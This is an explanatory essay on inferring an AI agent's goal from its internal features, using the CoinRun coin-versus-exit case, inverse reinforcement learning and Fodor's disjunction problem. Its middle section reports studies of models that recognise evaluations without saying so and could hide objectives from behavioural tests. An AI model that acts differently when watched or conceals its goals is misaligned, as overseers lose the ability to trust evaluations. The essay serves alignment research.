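# Identifying a model's goal from its internal features, and ruling out accidental correlates

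## What does it mean to identify a model's goal from the inside?

Developers choose what to reward while training an AI system, but they do not directly choose the finished system's goal (or objective), meaning the outcome that its processing selects actions to bring about. They also cannot look the goal up, because training produces a very large set of numbers and no written statement of purpose. Interpretability research, which studies how trained neural networks work internally, suggests one way to identify the goal, which is to find an internal state that tracks it and read the goal from that state. The main obstacle is that a state that tracks the goal in every case a researcher has examined may equally track something that only accompanied the goal in those cases.

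### Reward, intended goal, learned goal

In reinforcement learning, a training algorithm adjusts a network so that its actions earn more reward, a numerical score. Developers write the rule that assigns this reward, such as ten points for touching a coin. The intended goal is the outcome they hope the rule will produce. The learned goal is the outcome the trained network actually steers towards, and it can differ from the intended goal even when the reward rule captures the intended goal perfectly.

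*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this last possibility. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue something other than the reward it trained on. For example, it might still dodge obstacles but navigate competently to the wrong place. This differs from a failure of capabilities, where the agent does nothing sensible in the new environment. It also differs from a badly written reward, where the agent scores highly while doing what nobody wanted, because a misgeneralising agent scores poorly even though the reward is good.

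### What there is to see inside a network

A neural network turns an input into an output through a stack of layers. Each layer computes numbers, called activations, that change with the input. A feature is a measurable state of these activations. In the simplest case, it is the activity of a single artificial neuron. But according to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025), many researchers now think that networks spread features across many neurons, as nearly perpendicular directions in the space of activations.

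A probe is a small classifier used to detect one property chosen in advance. The researcher records a network's activations on many inputs, labels each input (coin in view or no coin in view), and trains the classifier to predict the label from the activations. If it succeeds on new inputs, the activations carry usable information about the property, but the network itself may not use that information.

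A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels, that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. The researcher then inspects which inputs activate each direction and names it. Williams and colleagues point out that the researcher's settings partly determine how many directions the dictionary contains and how fine-grained they are, and that the field has no principled way to choose between settings.

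An intervention is a deliberate change to an internal state, made to see what changes downstream. Researchers may delete the state (ablation), add to it (steering), or overwrite it with the corresponding state from another run (patching). If patching a state from run A into run B moves B's output towards A's, the state made a causal difference.

All of these methods find or alter internal states, but a state's content, meaning what it stands for, is a separate question. The word "feature" tends to blur the two. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from well-known interpretability papers in which "feature" sometimes means a direction inside the network and sometimes a property of the picture, such as a curve or a dog's snout. Philosophers call the internal state the vehicle and distinguish it from its content, much as we distinguish the lines on a map from the territory.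 A researcher can know exactly which direction in which layer becomes active and still be wrong about what it stands for.

### The coin and the exit

CoinRun is a two-dimensional video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The game generates its levels procedurally, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a route. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on a version in which the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. Touching it ended the episode and earned a reward of 10, the only reward available. After training, they moved the coin to random places the agents could reach. The agents generally ignored it and continued to the end of the level as competently as before.

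The agent still collected the coin fairly often because the coin often lay in its path, so the experimenters compared it with a policy that could not see the coin. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels and the baseline agent in 55.50%. A plausible reason for the small gap is that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava, and it kept moving right past the coin. Without the baseline, the 59% might suggest that the agent was moderately interested in coins.

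Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level later coped with coins placed anywhere. Developers who foresee the confusion can therefore often train it away, but this doesn't help someone who has a finished agent and wants to know what it pursues.

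"The exit" is only a rough description of what the agent had learned. The trained system had two parts, an actor that picks the moves and a critic that estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic's estimate rose sharply at the end of the level, and a coin had no discernible effect on it. The experimenters then built levels with an end wall that the character could walk through. The actor walked through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic gave its highest value to the spot just before the wall. This suggests that the actor had learned something like "move right", that the critic had learned something like "be at the wall", and that neither had learned "get the coin".

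A tidied version of the case isolates the problem. Suppose that an agent has trained only in levels where the coin lies at the exit. A researcher finds a feature, F, inside its network that fires in training whenever the coin and the exit are in view, and at no other time. The agent's goal might be COIN (reach the coin), EXIT (reach the exit) or COIN-OR-EXIT (reach either one). In the training levels "place with a coin" and "place with an exit" are coextensive, meaning that they apply to exactly the same spots, and so all three goals call for the same moves. They come apart only in a separating case, a situation in which two candidate goals that usually coincide demand different things. If the agent always heads for the nearest thing that satisfies its goal, the cases look like this:

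| Level | COIN | EXIT | COIN-OR-EXIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the exit (training) | run to the end | run to the end | run to the end |
| Coin halfway to the exit | stop at the coin | run past the coin | stop at the coin |
| Coin far behind the agent, exit close ahead | turn back | run to the exit | run to the exit |

Separating all three goals takes at least two levels of this kind, because on any single level an agent with the disjunctive goal does what an agent with one of the other two goals would do.

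### Why behaviour leaves the goal open

The coin agent is a small instance of a general result. Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of how to infer a reward function from the behaviour of an agent that acts optimally for it, and Ng and Russell introduced the problem in 2000 with *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. A key issue there is what they call degeneracy: a large set of reward functions makes the same observed policy optimal. (A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state.) The result itself is compact. In an environment with finitely many states, a policy π is optimal for a reward R exactly when, for every available action a,

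(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here R lists the reward of each state, P_π and P_a hold the probabilities of moving from state to state under the policy and under action a, I is the identity matrix, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The inequalities mean that the agent can't do better in any state by taking another action once and then returning to its policy. They are linear, so the rewards that satisfy them normally fill a whole region. A reward of zero in every state always satisfies them, because every action is then optimal.

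Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that multiplying a reward by a positive number, or adding the same constant to every state, never changes what an optimal agent does in any environment. They call this representational unidentifiability, include the all-zero reward under the same heading, and set it aside. The ambiguity that matters is experimental unidentifiability, where two rewards would produce different behaviour in some environment but not in the observed one. In their example, an agent in a walled grid always takes a shortest path to a square x. It could make the same moves if only x were rewarding, or if another square y, which lies on some of the shortest paths, were mildly rewarding too.

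COIN and EXIT are related in this second way. More training levels of the same kind cannot help tell them apart, because the coin is at the exit in every one.

Failures are also ambiguous, because an agent that misses an outcome may be pursuing it badly or not pursuing it at all. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, asked GPT-OSS-20B to navigate grids to a marked square, and its share of optimal moves fell as the grids grew larger and more cluttered. An observer who took every wrong turn as a sign of another goal would infer new goals in the harder grids, where the model may just be navigating worse. In one variant, the grid held a key but no door to open. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. The key could have been a weak goal or just a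 distraction, and the moves are not enough to tell which.

Langosco and colleagues found a formal way, in a toy setting, to distinguish a policy that lacks skill from one that pursues the wrong goal. They compared how probable a trajectory would be if it came from an agent pursuing some reward with how probable it would be if it came from a "device", an arbitrary policy with no aim. The probability of "agent" was 0.9999 for a policy that went to the square where the goal used to be, and 0.07 for one that got stuck when its starting point moved. Their grid was small enough to list every square as a possible goal, but they concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

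### When the observer designs the environments

Experimental unidentifiability depends on which environments the observer has watched, so an observer who can build new ones can learn much more from behaviour. Amin and Singh prove this for an experimenter with complete control over how actions lead from state to state. In the first stage of their procedure, the experimenter pairs off the states and lets the agent choose, within each pair, between staying put and moving to the other. Each round halves the number of candidates until only the best state is left, and the same method finds the worst. In the second stage, the agent chooses, at every remaining state, between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and otherwise to the best. Adjusting α until the agent's preference flips measures how much that state is worth to it. For d states and a tolerated error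 of ε, the procedure takes on the order of log(d/ε) experiments.

Choosing the environments also helps a weaker experimenter who can only put up walls in a ten-by-ten grid. With a single maze, the best of the standard methods left an error above 5 on a reward whose maximum was 10, while a series of mazes chosen to be informative recovered the reward effectively. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch later showed that, for agents that choose with some built-in randomness, an observer can resolve the ambiguity by seeing behaviour for one reward under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments.

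Two well-chosen levels are enough to decide between the coin agent's three candidate goals. But the theorem depends on assumptions, which Arghal and colleagues list: the environment is fully observable, having a goal means maximising a utility function optimally, the agent generalises perfectly to every new environment, and the observer can intervene. They judge these conditions unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. Even the original CoinRun agent fits them poorly, since its actor and critic did not agree on one proxy. The theorem also assumes an all-powerful experimenter, whereas a real one has to think of a rival goal before building a level that tests for it. Moving the coin separates COIN from EXIT, but telling "move right" from "move to the wall" required a permeable wall.

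### What an internal reading would add

One reason to look for a goal in a model's internal states is that they might show the goal before the model does harm. Researchers can easily and safely test the coin agent by moving the coin from its usual place and watching where the agent goes. For a system whose candidate goals lead to different behavior only in a rare or irreversible situation, relying on observation means waiting for the harm to happen.

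Some evidence suggests that states roughly like this exist. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave a 32-billion-parameter coding model lists of two to four small programming tasks to complete in order. They found 122 attention heads (components that carry information from one position in the text to another) whose combined output encodes the next task. To read it, they injected that output into a second run of the same model and asked it to describe the operation. The description matched the next task about 60% of the time at the end of the preceding line of code, and over 90% of the time at the indentation, three tokens before the relevant code began. However, these readings come only shortly before the code for the task, and because the tasks were in the prompt, the method recovered a sub-goal the experimenters already knew, which is easier than identifying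 a goal that nobody wrote down.

The other reason to look inside a model is that it may behave differently when it is being tested. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) treats this as a problem of identifiability. If a model's behaviour can depend on any signal that correlates with being evaluated, then several hypotheses about its underlying objectives can predict exactly the same distribution of test results but different behaviour outside the test. A finite set of behavioural tests can therefore only narrow the possibilities to a class of models that comply under the test conditions. This result depends on the assumption about evaluation signals, and tests can still expose violations and bound how a model behaves within the tested regime.

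Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, apply the point to regulation. They reviewed 21 governance instruments and argue that these increasingly call for evidence of properties like the absence of hidden objectives. Behavioural evaluation cannot supply that evidence, because a model that conceals an objective during evaluation leaves the same record as a model that never had one. Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural evidence for narrower claims, such as bounds on bias or robustness, and say that interpretability is not yet mature enough to supply the missing evidence on its own.

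There is evidence for the worry about tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute of two versions of Anthropic's Claude. When the institute asked after the interaction, Opus 4.6 recognised evaluations 45.5% of the time, against 12.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Yet the rate of spontaneous mentions of being evaluated fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Reading what a model writes is evidently a poor way to find out whether it has noticed a test. The internal readouts that Donnelly and colleagues tried did not reliably detect this unspoken recognition either.

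Another problem is that checking an internal identifier requires cases in which the goal is already known. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that attributing beliefs and goals to current language models is difficult at best and possibly underdetermined. For example, a model trained to misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears may be pursuing an aim or executing something closer to a conditioned reflex. The researcher who labels the example has to decide which, and labels based on behaviour will be as ambiguous as the behaviour itself.

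### Predicting, representing, driving

Someone who announces that F "is" the agent's goal feature could be making any of three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The weakest claim is that F predicts the goal, meaning an observer can tell from F's activity what the agent is about to pursue. Probes and similar readouts test this. The claim holds for a range of cases, but it can be true for uninteresting reasons. For example, if F responds to a wall texture that appears only at the end of a level, it will predict where the agent is heading in every training level.

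The claim that F represents the goal is a claim about what F stands for. If F stands for the coin, firing at an exit without a coin is an error, but if F stands for the exit, the same firing is correct. A record of when F fires isn't enough to determine which one it stands for. Nor can we say that F simply means whatever sets it off, because then it could never be wrong, which philosophers call the disjunction problem. Even if F does represent the coin, the agent may not be pursuing it, since an agent can track the coin's position and still run past it every time.

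The claim that F drives pursuit of the goal is causal, so testing it requires interventions, such as the edits experimenters have made to the activations of maze-solving networks. When Sen Sharma and colleagues transplanted the encoding of a task from a Python program into a C++ program, the model carried out that task in C++, with a mean success rate of about 87% for encodings taken at the indentation. Their further tests show that "drives" can mean either "is sufficient for" or "is necessary for". With the 122 heads intact and about 93% of the heads in the later layers cut off from the task description, the model still performed the next task, so access through those 122 heads was sufficient. But cutting off only the 122 heads did little damage, because the model had other routes to the description. Performance dropped sharply only when the experimenters cut off a broader set of 250 heads.

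A feature can also drive behaviour without representing the goal. If F signalled lava ahead, switching it on would change the agent's course, but nobody would conclude that lava was its goal. And a successful intervention does not by itself establish what the feature represents. Suppose a researcher switches F on early in a training level and the agent heads for the far end. F evidently helps steer the agent, but the coin and the exit are both at the far end, so the result fits COIN, EXIT and COIN-OR-EXIT equally well.

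## Why is tracking a goal not the same as representing it?

The feature F fires in training whenever the coin and the exit are in view. Interpretability researchers often decide what a direction stands for by looking at which inputs activate it, and name it after them. From the 1970s onwards, philosophers of mind tried to build a theory of meaning on the same idea, and they ran into a problem that also applies to F.

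### The disjunction problem

The philosophers wanted to explain how a physical state, such as a pattern of brain activity, can be about something else. They couldn't appeal to what the state means or what anyone intends by it, because that would assume what they were trying to explain. Causation seemed to avoid this problem. Perhaps a thought is about dogs because dogs cause it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the analogy of a photograph of one of two identical twins. The photograph resembles both twins equally, but it is of Judy, not Trudy, because Judy played the right causal part in producing it.

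Jerry Fodor, an American philosopher who himself favoured a causal theory, gave the main objection its best-known form in *Semantics, Wisconsin style* (1984) and returned to it in his book *Psychosemantics* (1987). Robert Cummins goes through the later version in *Covariance II*, a chapter on Fodor's account. It starts from what Fodor calls the crude causal theory, on which a type of internal symbol expresses whatever property reliably causes it. Now imagine someone who looks out of a window at night, sees a cow and takes it for a horse. Call the brain state that horses usually produce HORSE. The argument runs as follows:

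1. HORSE means whatever reliably causes it.
2. Horses cause HORSE, but so do cows at night.
3. HORSE therefore means "horse or cow at night".
4. The animal outside is a cow at night, so it is a horse or a cow at night.
5. HORSE is therefore correct, and the person has made no mistake.

The same steps work for any other cause, so under the crude theory no representation can be mistaken. Cummins points out that we can always make a cause reliable by describing the circumstances in enough detail, so we can't rule out cows by requiring that the cause of HORSE be reliable. Some mistakes are also systematic. If someone takes every shrew for a mouse, shrews reliably cause their "mouse" state, and under the crude theory that state is again correct.

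This is a serious defect because philosophers often regard the capacity to misrepresent as essential to representing anything, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains. Smoke indicates fire, but it can't be false the way a thought can, and a theory of what thoughts are about has to allow for false thoughts.

We can put numbers on the problem for F. Suppose that a researcher records 1,000 scenes from training. The coin and the exit both appear in the same 500 scenes, neither appears in the others, and F fires in exactly those 500. Mutual information measures how much one variable tells an observer about another. Between F and the coin it is

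I(F; coin) = Σ p(f, c) log₂ [p(f, c) / (p(f) p(c))] = 2 × ½ × log₂(½ / ¼) = 1 bit.

The sum runs over the two combinations that occur, "F fires, coin present" and "F silent, coin absent", each with probability ½. This gives one bit, the most an on-off feature can carry. But we get the same result if we replace "coin" with "exit" or "coin or exit", because all three descriptions fit the same 500 scenes.

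Suppose the researcher adds 100 scenes with an exit and no coin, and 100 with a coin and no exit. F fires at all 100 lone exits and at 20 lone coins that happen to lie against a tall wall like the one at the end of a level. Over all 1,200 scenes, F carries about 0.89 bits of information about whether an exit is present, but almost exactly 1 bit about whether the scene contains "an exit, or a coin against a tall wall". Fodor argues that, in general, a state correlates better with the disjunction of its causes than with any one of them, so if its content is whatever it correlates with best, its content is the disjunction. On that theory, F was correct to fire at the 20 coins, although it seems natural to say that F stands for the exit and misfired 20 times.

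The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed in 1981 that what a symbol stands for is settled during learning. A teacher makes sure that only horses set off HORSE while the learner is acquiring it, so if a cow sets it off afterwards, that is an error. Fodor objected that there is no principled moment at which a person stops learning a symbol and starts using it. The coin agent does have such a moment, when its developers stop training it, but Fodor's main objection still applies. If a cow at night had turned up during learning, it would have set off HORSE then too. So if we count what would have happened as well as what did, learning linked HORSE to "horse or cow at night". Likewise, the agent never met an exit without a coin in training. If F would have fired at one, the training correlation can't have made F stand for the coin alone.

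Another reply is that a state represents only what causes it in normal conditions, such as good light. Fodor answered with the example of a metal coin in his pocket. The coin's diameter varies with air temperature if his body temperature is fixed, and with his body temperature if the air temperature is fixed. Nothing about the coin makes one of these the thing it represents and the other a background condition. We can make that distinction for a thermometer only because we know what a thermometer is for.

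Later theories appeal to a state's function or, in Fodor's own case, to the way one causal link depends on another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no approach has won general agreement. The blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* recounts a conversation with three philosophers connected to Rutgers University, where Fodor taught. They regarded the whole project as a failure, but the blogger thought it had made important progress.

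### Error, coextension and distance

Besides the disjunction problem, two others make it hard to say what F stands for. It helps to keep the three separate because their remedies differ.

The disjunction problem is mainly about error. When F fires at a coin against a tall wall, the researcher has to decide whether F has misfired or represents something broader than the exit. More data does not settle this, because every unexpected firing raises the same question. The researcher still needs a standard for when F fires correctly.

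But some causes of a state are irrelevant to its content without being errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?", which can make someone think of dogs. The person has no false belief, but a causal theory still has to explain why their thought is about dogs and not about "dogs or questions". Similarly, a researcher can cause F to fire by switching it on artificially, but that doesn't mean F stands for "coin, exit or researcher".

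Coextension, where two properties always occur together, is a problem even for a feature that never misfires. F is perfectly accurate in the 1,000 training scenes, but its activations match the coin and the exit equally well. How serious this is depends on how firmly the two properties are linked. The coin and the exit coincide only because the developers built the levels that way, so one new level can separate them.

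The philosopher W. V. Quine used the harder example of creatures with hearts and creatures with kidneys. If every creature with a heart also has kidneys, no survey of actual animals will separate the two properties, although we can imagine an animal with only one. Similarly, an agent's goal could match the intended goal everywhere in the present environment and differ from it only when the agent, or someone else, produces something new.

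"Triangular" and "trilateral" are even harder to tell apart. Every closed figure with three straight sides has three angles, and vice versa, so no case could separate them. For most purposes this shouldn't worry a developer, because an agent that collects triangular tiles and one that collects trilateral tiles aim at the same tiles in every possible world. They might still make different mistakes, since a tile with a hidden corner could fool an agent that counts corners but not one that counts sides.

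According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)*, Fodor came to think that concepts of the same thing can differ in the internal symbols that carry them. The concepts of the morning star and the evening star both refer to Venus, but only the first has "morning" as a part. A researcher could look for a similar difference in a network by checking whether it builds its triangle feature out of corners or sides.

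The distance problem is how to decide which stage of a causal chain a feature represents. The game places a coin in the level and draws it, the picture reaches the network as pixels, early layers respond to colours and curves, and eventually F fires. F could stand for the coin, the picture or the pixel pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same question about seeing a dog, where the candidates include the dog and its projection on the retina. It adds that appealing to normal conditions doesn't help, because even in the best light both the dog and its projection lead to the "dog" state.

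Correlation is a particularly bad guide here. If the network computes F from the pixels alone, then the pixels determine F completely, whereas a coin may be hidden or drawn in an unusual way. A theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, makes this general: when the coin influences F only through the pixels,

I(F; coin) ≤ I(F; pixels).

A researcher who always chooses the best correlate will therefore never have a reason to identify the agent's goal as the coin rather than coin-like pixels. Yet the two would be very different goals, because an agent that pursues coin-like pixels could succeed by making a picture of a coin appear on its screen.

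### The problem in interpretability

AI alignment researcher John Wentworth and philosopher Steve Petersen apply the disjunction problem to neural networks in their dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*. They think interpretability researchers who try to work out what a network represents from its activations have basically the same task as the philosophers who tried to work out what brains represent from physical facts about them.

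Their main example is an image generator that removes noise from a picture. Suppose it contains an activation vector for horses. Given a noisy picture of a cow at night, the vector becomes active and the network produces a horse. A researcher using correlational methods to find the horse vector would look for one that is active if and only if the picture shows a horse. The real horse vector fails this test because the network sometimes mistakes a cow for a horse, so the researcher could reject it. Even if they found it, they would see it respond to horses and some cows, and might wrongly conclude that it is polysemantic, meaning that it stands for several unrelated things.

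Petersen is less sure how to apply the idea to language models. If a model writes that the earth is flat, we can call this false, but we are applying our own standard, as when we find an error in Wikipedia. If the model's task is to predict the next word, it may have done that well. It is unclear what would count as a mistake by the model's own standards.

One commenter on the published dialogue warns that an unexpected firing may come from the researcher's tool. A sparse autoencoder's "cat" direction might respond to raccoons even though the network's own cat detector doesn't. Or the detector might also respond to raccoons, but later layers correct the error.

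Another commenter's solution is to count HORSE as mistaken only if it leads to bad predictions. Someone who sees the animal outside might expect a 50% chance that a flashlight would reveal brown fur and a 50% chance that it would reveal black and white patches. In that case, "horse or cow at night" may accurately describe what the state means. But if they confidently expect a horse and the light reveals a cow, they were wrong.

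I think this is the best reply in the thread because it considers what the system does with a state as well as what caused it. It also suggests an experiment. The image generator's finished picture shows what the network interpreted the noisy picture as.

But the reply is less helpful when a prediction depends on several states at once. The coin agent's critic predicted the most reward at the spot just before the end wall, even when the coin was elsewhere. There are two possible explanations for this error. The critic might have treated the spot as having a coin, and correctly associated coins with reward. Or it might have correctly registered the end of the level, and wrongly associated it with reward. Quine pointed out that we test our beliefs against experience together, not one at a time, so a failed prediction alone can't tell us which belief to give up. To decide between the two explanations,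 a researcher would need to check another prediction, such as whether the network predicts that a coin will be visible when the agent arrives.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, draw on Fodor to criticise the evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis holds that AI models' internal representations become more alike as the models improve, because they are all approximating the same underlying reality. The evidence comes from kernel alignment, in which a researcher measures how similar one model's activations are for each pair of inputs, then compares these similarities with a second model's. Landau and Keren argue that such covariance-based methods cannot resolve the disjunction problem. The methods can show that two systems organise their inputs in similar ways, but not why a state represents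 one thing rather than another, or what would count as an error.

Suppose F stands for the coin in one coin agent and for the exit in another. In the 1,000 training scenes, F fires in the same 500 for both agents. Any two scenes that match on F in one agent also match in the other, so the two features align perfectly even though they stand for different things. If we tested the agents on scenes where the coin and the exit are apart, the alignment would probably drop. The drop would show that the agents differ, but not what F stands for in either.

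Landau and Keren's paper is a conceptual argument about convergence between models and reports no experiments on goals. It cites a mathematical result from Gröger and colleagues that larger models offer more opportunities for chance correlations. I think the main argument also applies to probes, because a probe's accuracy also measures how activations covary with a label. Correlations can still rule out a candidate, as a level with the coin moved might rule out the coin. But Landau and Keren think that to support a claim about what a model represents, researchers would have to identify the states that carry content, explain how those states contribute to success and failure at a task, and describe their causal role in the model's processing.

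### Beliefs about the coin and desires for it

Almost all the states discussed above register how things are. A goal state is supposed to play a different role, which raises a further difficulty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes everyday psychology as involving belief-like states, which represent the world and guide behaviour, and desire-like states, which represent goals and motivate behaviour. We assess the two differently. If there is no coin ahead, someone's belief that there is one is false, while their desire for one is unsatisfied but not mistaken.

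Wentworth and Petersen mention desire-like states at the start of their dialogue, but all their worked examples involve belief-like states. Fodor's 1984 paper also focuses on states that can be true or false. So even a complete solution to the disjunction problem for beliefs might not tell us how to identify a goal.

A desire can exist while its object is absent. *Anxiety about the internal*, a post on a philosophy blog, gives the example of someone who longs for chocolate cake before there is any nearby. People can also hope to meet a unicorn. Objects that don't exist are an awkward special case for a causal theory of belief, because something merely possible can't cause anything, but the object of a goal is normally absent. If the coin agent's goal is COIN, that goal is the outcome of reaching the coin. This outcome is still in the future while the agent is running and may never happen,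 so it can't cause the goal state.

This has a stark consequence for anyone who searches for goals by correlation. Suppose that a feature G keeps the agent pursuing the coin, and that G is equally active in all 1,000 training scenes. Because G never varies, its entropy H(G), which measures how much information it can carry, is zero. The mutual information between two variables can't exceed the entropy of either, and so

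I(G; coin) ≤ H(G) = 0.

If the researcher ranks features by how much information they carry about the coin, F ranks first with 1 bit and G ranks last with none, even though G is the goal state. F may just be a belief-like state that registers where coins are. An agent trained to avoid coins would need such a state as much as one trained to collect them.

Some desires even correlate with the absence of the thing desired. Hunger is usually strongest when someone has gone without food, and it fades as they eat. A researcher who labelled hunger only by what it correlates with might call it a "no food" detector.

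Correlational methods can still find goals that vary. Sen Sharma and colleagues could look for the encoding of a model's next task because they gave the model different lists of tasks. The coin agent has the same goal in every level, whatever goal it learned in training. A researcher could train many agents with different goals and compare their activations, but would first need to know each agent's goal.

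A defender of correlational methods could argue that goals borrow their content from perception. On Fodor's representational theory of mind, believing and wanting are different relations to the same stock of internal symbols. If a network works like this, a researcher could use perception to identify the feature that stands for coins, then check whether that feature also plays the role of a goal. This strategy seems reasonable, but the disjunction problem would carry over from the perceptual feature to the goal, and we would need evidence that the network reuses its features this way. The coin agent's actor seems to follow the rule "move right" and may not represent a destination at all.

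The commenter's test, which looks for bad predictions, doesn't extend to goals either. Imagine two agents in a level with the coin halfway along. Both correctly predict everything that would happen if they stopped at the coin and if they ran on, but one stops and the other runs on. They have different goals, even though neither has made a bad prediction.

A crude way to define a goal by its effects is to say that an agent's goal is whatever its goal state reliably causes. This definition has the disjunction problem in reverse, because it makes failure impossible, much as the crude causal theory of belief made error impossible. Suppose that an agent reaches the coin in four levels out of five and falls into lava in the fifth. By this definition its goal is "coin or lava", so falling into lava counts as success.

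Beliefs and desires also produce behaviour together, so a mistaken belief can look like a different desire. An agent that runs to the exit might have the goal EXIT and an accurate internal map of the level, or the goal COIN and an internal state that wrongly places the coin at the exit. One way to tell these apart is to put the coin in plain view somewhere else and check that the network has registered its position. If the agent then turns towards the coin, it probably ran to the exit earlier because it was wrong about where the coin was. If the network has registered the coin's position and the agent still runs past, the goal COIN is much harder to defend.

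A feature that tracks the coin is useful for this check even if it is not the goal, because it shows whether the agent had the information it would need to pursue the coin. In the original experiment, the coin had no effect on the critic, but this could mean either that the critic detected the coin and assigned it no value or that it never detected the coin.

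## What separates a lawful mapping from an accidental one?

In all 1,000 training scenes, F fires whenever a coin is in view and whenever an exit is in view. These two patterns lead to different predictions only for scenes that never occurred in training, such as one with a coin halfway along the level. To predict when F will fire in those scenes, we need to know which pattern reflects how the network works and which is a by-product of how the developers built the levels.

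### Lawlike and accidental generalisations

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman distinguished lawlike generalisations from accidental ones. Both can be true of every observed case, but only lawlike ones support counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened in other circumstances. The generalisation that butter melts at 150 °F is lawlike, because it implies that a piece of butter nobody heated would have melted if someone had heated it to that temperature. The generalisation that every coin in Goodman's pocket on a certain day was silver is accidental. Even if it is true, it gives us no reason to think that a penny would have been silver if he had put it in his pocket that day.

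A lawful mapping between F and coins would support the claim "if the coin had been halfway along, F would have fired there". If F responds to exits and each exit just happened to have a coin, that claim is false, no matter how many training scenes fit the pattern.

Goodman also showed that the observed cases don't determine which patterns we should extend. He invented the word "grue", which applies to things examined before some future date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two words give different predictions for emeralds first examined after that date. A researcher could likewise invent a word that means "coin during training, exit afterwards", and F's record would fit it perfectly. Goodman answered that we should extend the words that have long been used in successful predictions. That helps less with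 the coin agent, because "coin" and "exit" have that history among humans, whereas the agent learned from pixels and rewards.

The line between lawlike and accidental is also less sharp than the pocket example suggests. The game's code puts the coin at the exit in every training level, so if it had generated one more level, the coin would have been at the exit there too. "Every coin lies at an exit" therefore supports some counterfactuals, and fails only when someone changes the code.

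### Dretske on information and learning

Fred Dretske built lawfulness into his definition of information in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). On his definition, F carries the information that there is a coin only if

P(coin | F fires, k) = 1 and P(coin | k) < 1,

where k is what the receiver already knows. The probability must also come from a lawful connection. A long run of coincidences carries no information, even if it never breaks.

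This standard is stricter than correlation. Suppose F responds to exits, and the developers put the coin somewhere else in 2% of levels. A coin now accompanies F about 98% of the time. A researcher measuring correlation would hardly notice the change, but on Dretske's definition F does not carry the information that there is a coin.

However, if the coin is always at the exit, the definition gives no clear answer, because the answer depends on what we hold fixed. A voltmeter's reading carries information about the voltage only if the resistance of its leads stays constant, and Dretske treats such constant conditions as part of the channel that carries the signal. If we treat the level-generating code in the same way, the coin's position at the exit is as dependable as anything else in the game, and F carries information about both the coin and the exit. If we let the code vary, F carries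 information only about whatever it would still occur with. We can't determine from the network whether to hold the code fixed.

Requiring a probability of 1 also means that a representation can never be wrong, so Dretske applied the requirement only to the learning period. Fodor objected that a cow at night could have triggered HORSE during that period. The problem is worse for the coin agent, because the rival cause was present in every training episode.

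Using the developers' intentions to determine what F stands for would make a theory of content circular, because it would explain what one state means by what someone else had in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Fodor's suspicion that Dretske's account implicitly relies on the teacher's intentions in this way. Such a theory would also be useless for finding misgeneralised goals. The developers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded it for touching the coin, so F would stand for the coin even in an agent that had never learned to respond to coins.

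The philosopher Jesse Prinz later combined Dretske's idea with Fodor's. As Artiga (2012) explains, Prinz thinks that a concept stands for something if it covaries lawfully with that thing and was originally caused by it, which makes the thing the concept's "incipient cause". This might exclude foxes from what DOG stands for if someone learned the concept from dogs, but it doesn't exclude exits from what F stands for, because F first fired at a place that had both a coin and an exit.

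### Fodor on which link depends on which

Fodor's own solution, which he refined in *A Theory of Content and Other Essays* (1990), compares a state's causes with one another. Foxes sometimes cause people to think "dog", but only because people mistake them for dogs. Foxes would stop causing the thought if dogs did, but dogs would still cause it if foxes stopped, a relation Fodor calls asymmetric dependence.

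Mariano, in *Double Disjunctivitis*, lists the four conditions in the 1990 version. Applied to F, they imply that F stands for coins if:

1. It is a law that coins cause F.
2. Coins have actually caused F on some occasions.
3. If anything else actually causes F, its doing so depends asymmetrically on coins causing F.
4. Something other than a coin has actually caused F.

Together these conditions are sufficient for F to stand for coins, but Fodor doesn't claim they are necessary. Condition 4 requires the symbol to have causes outside its content, which makes error possible.

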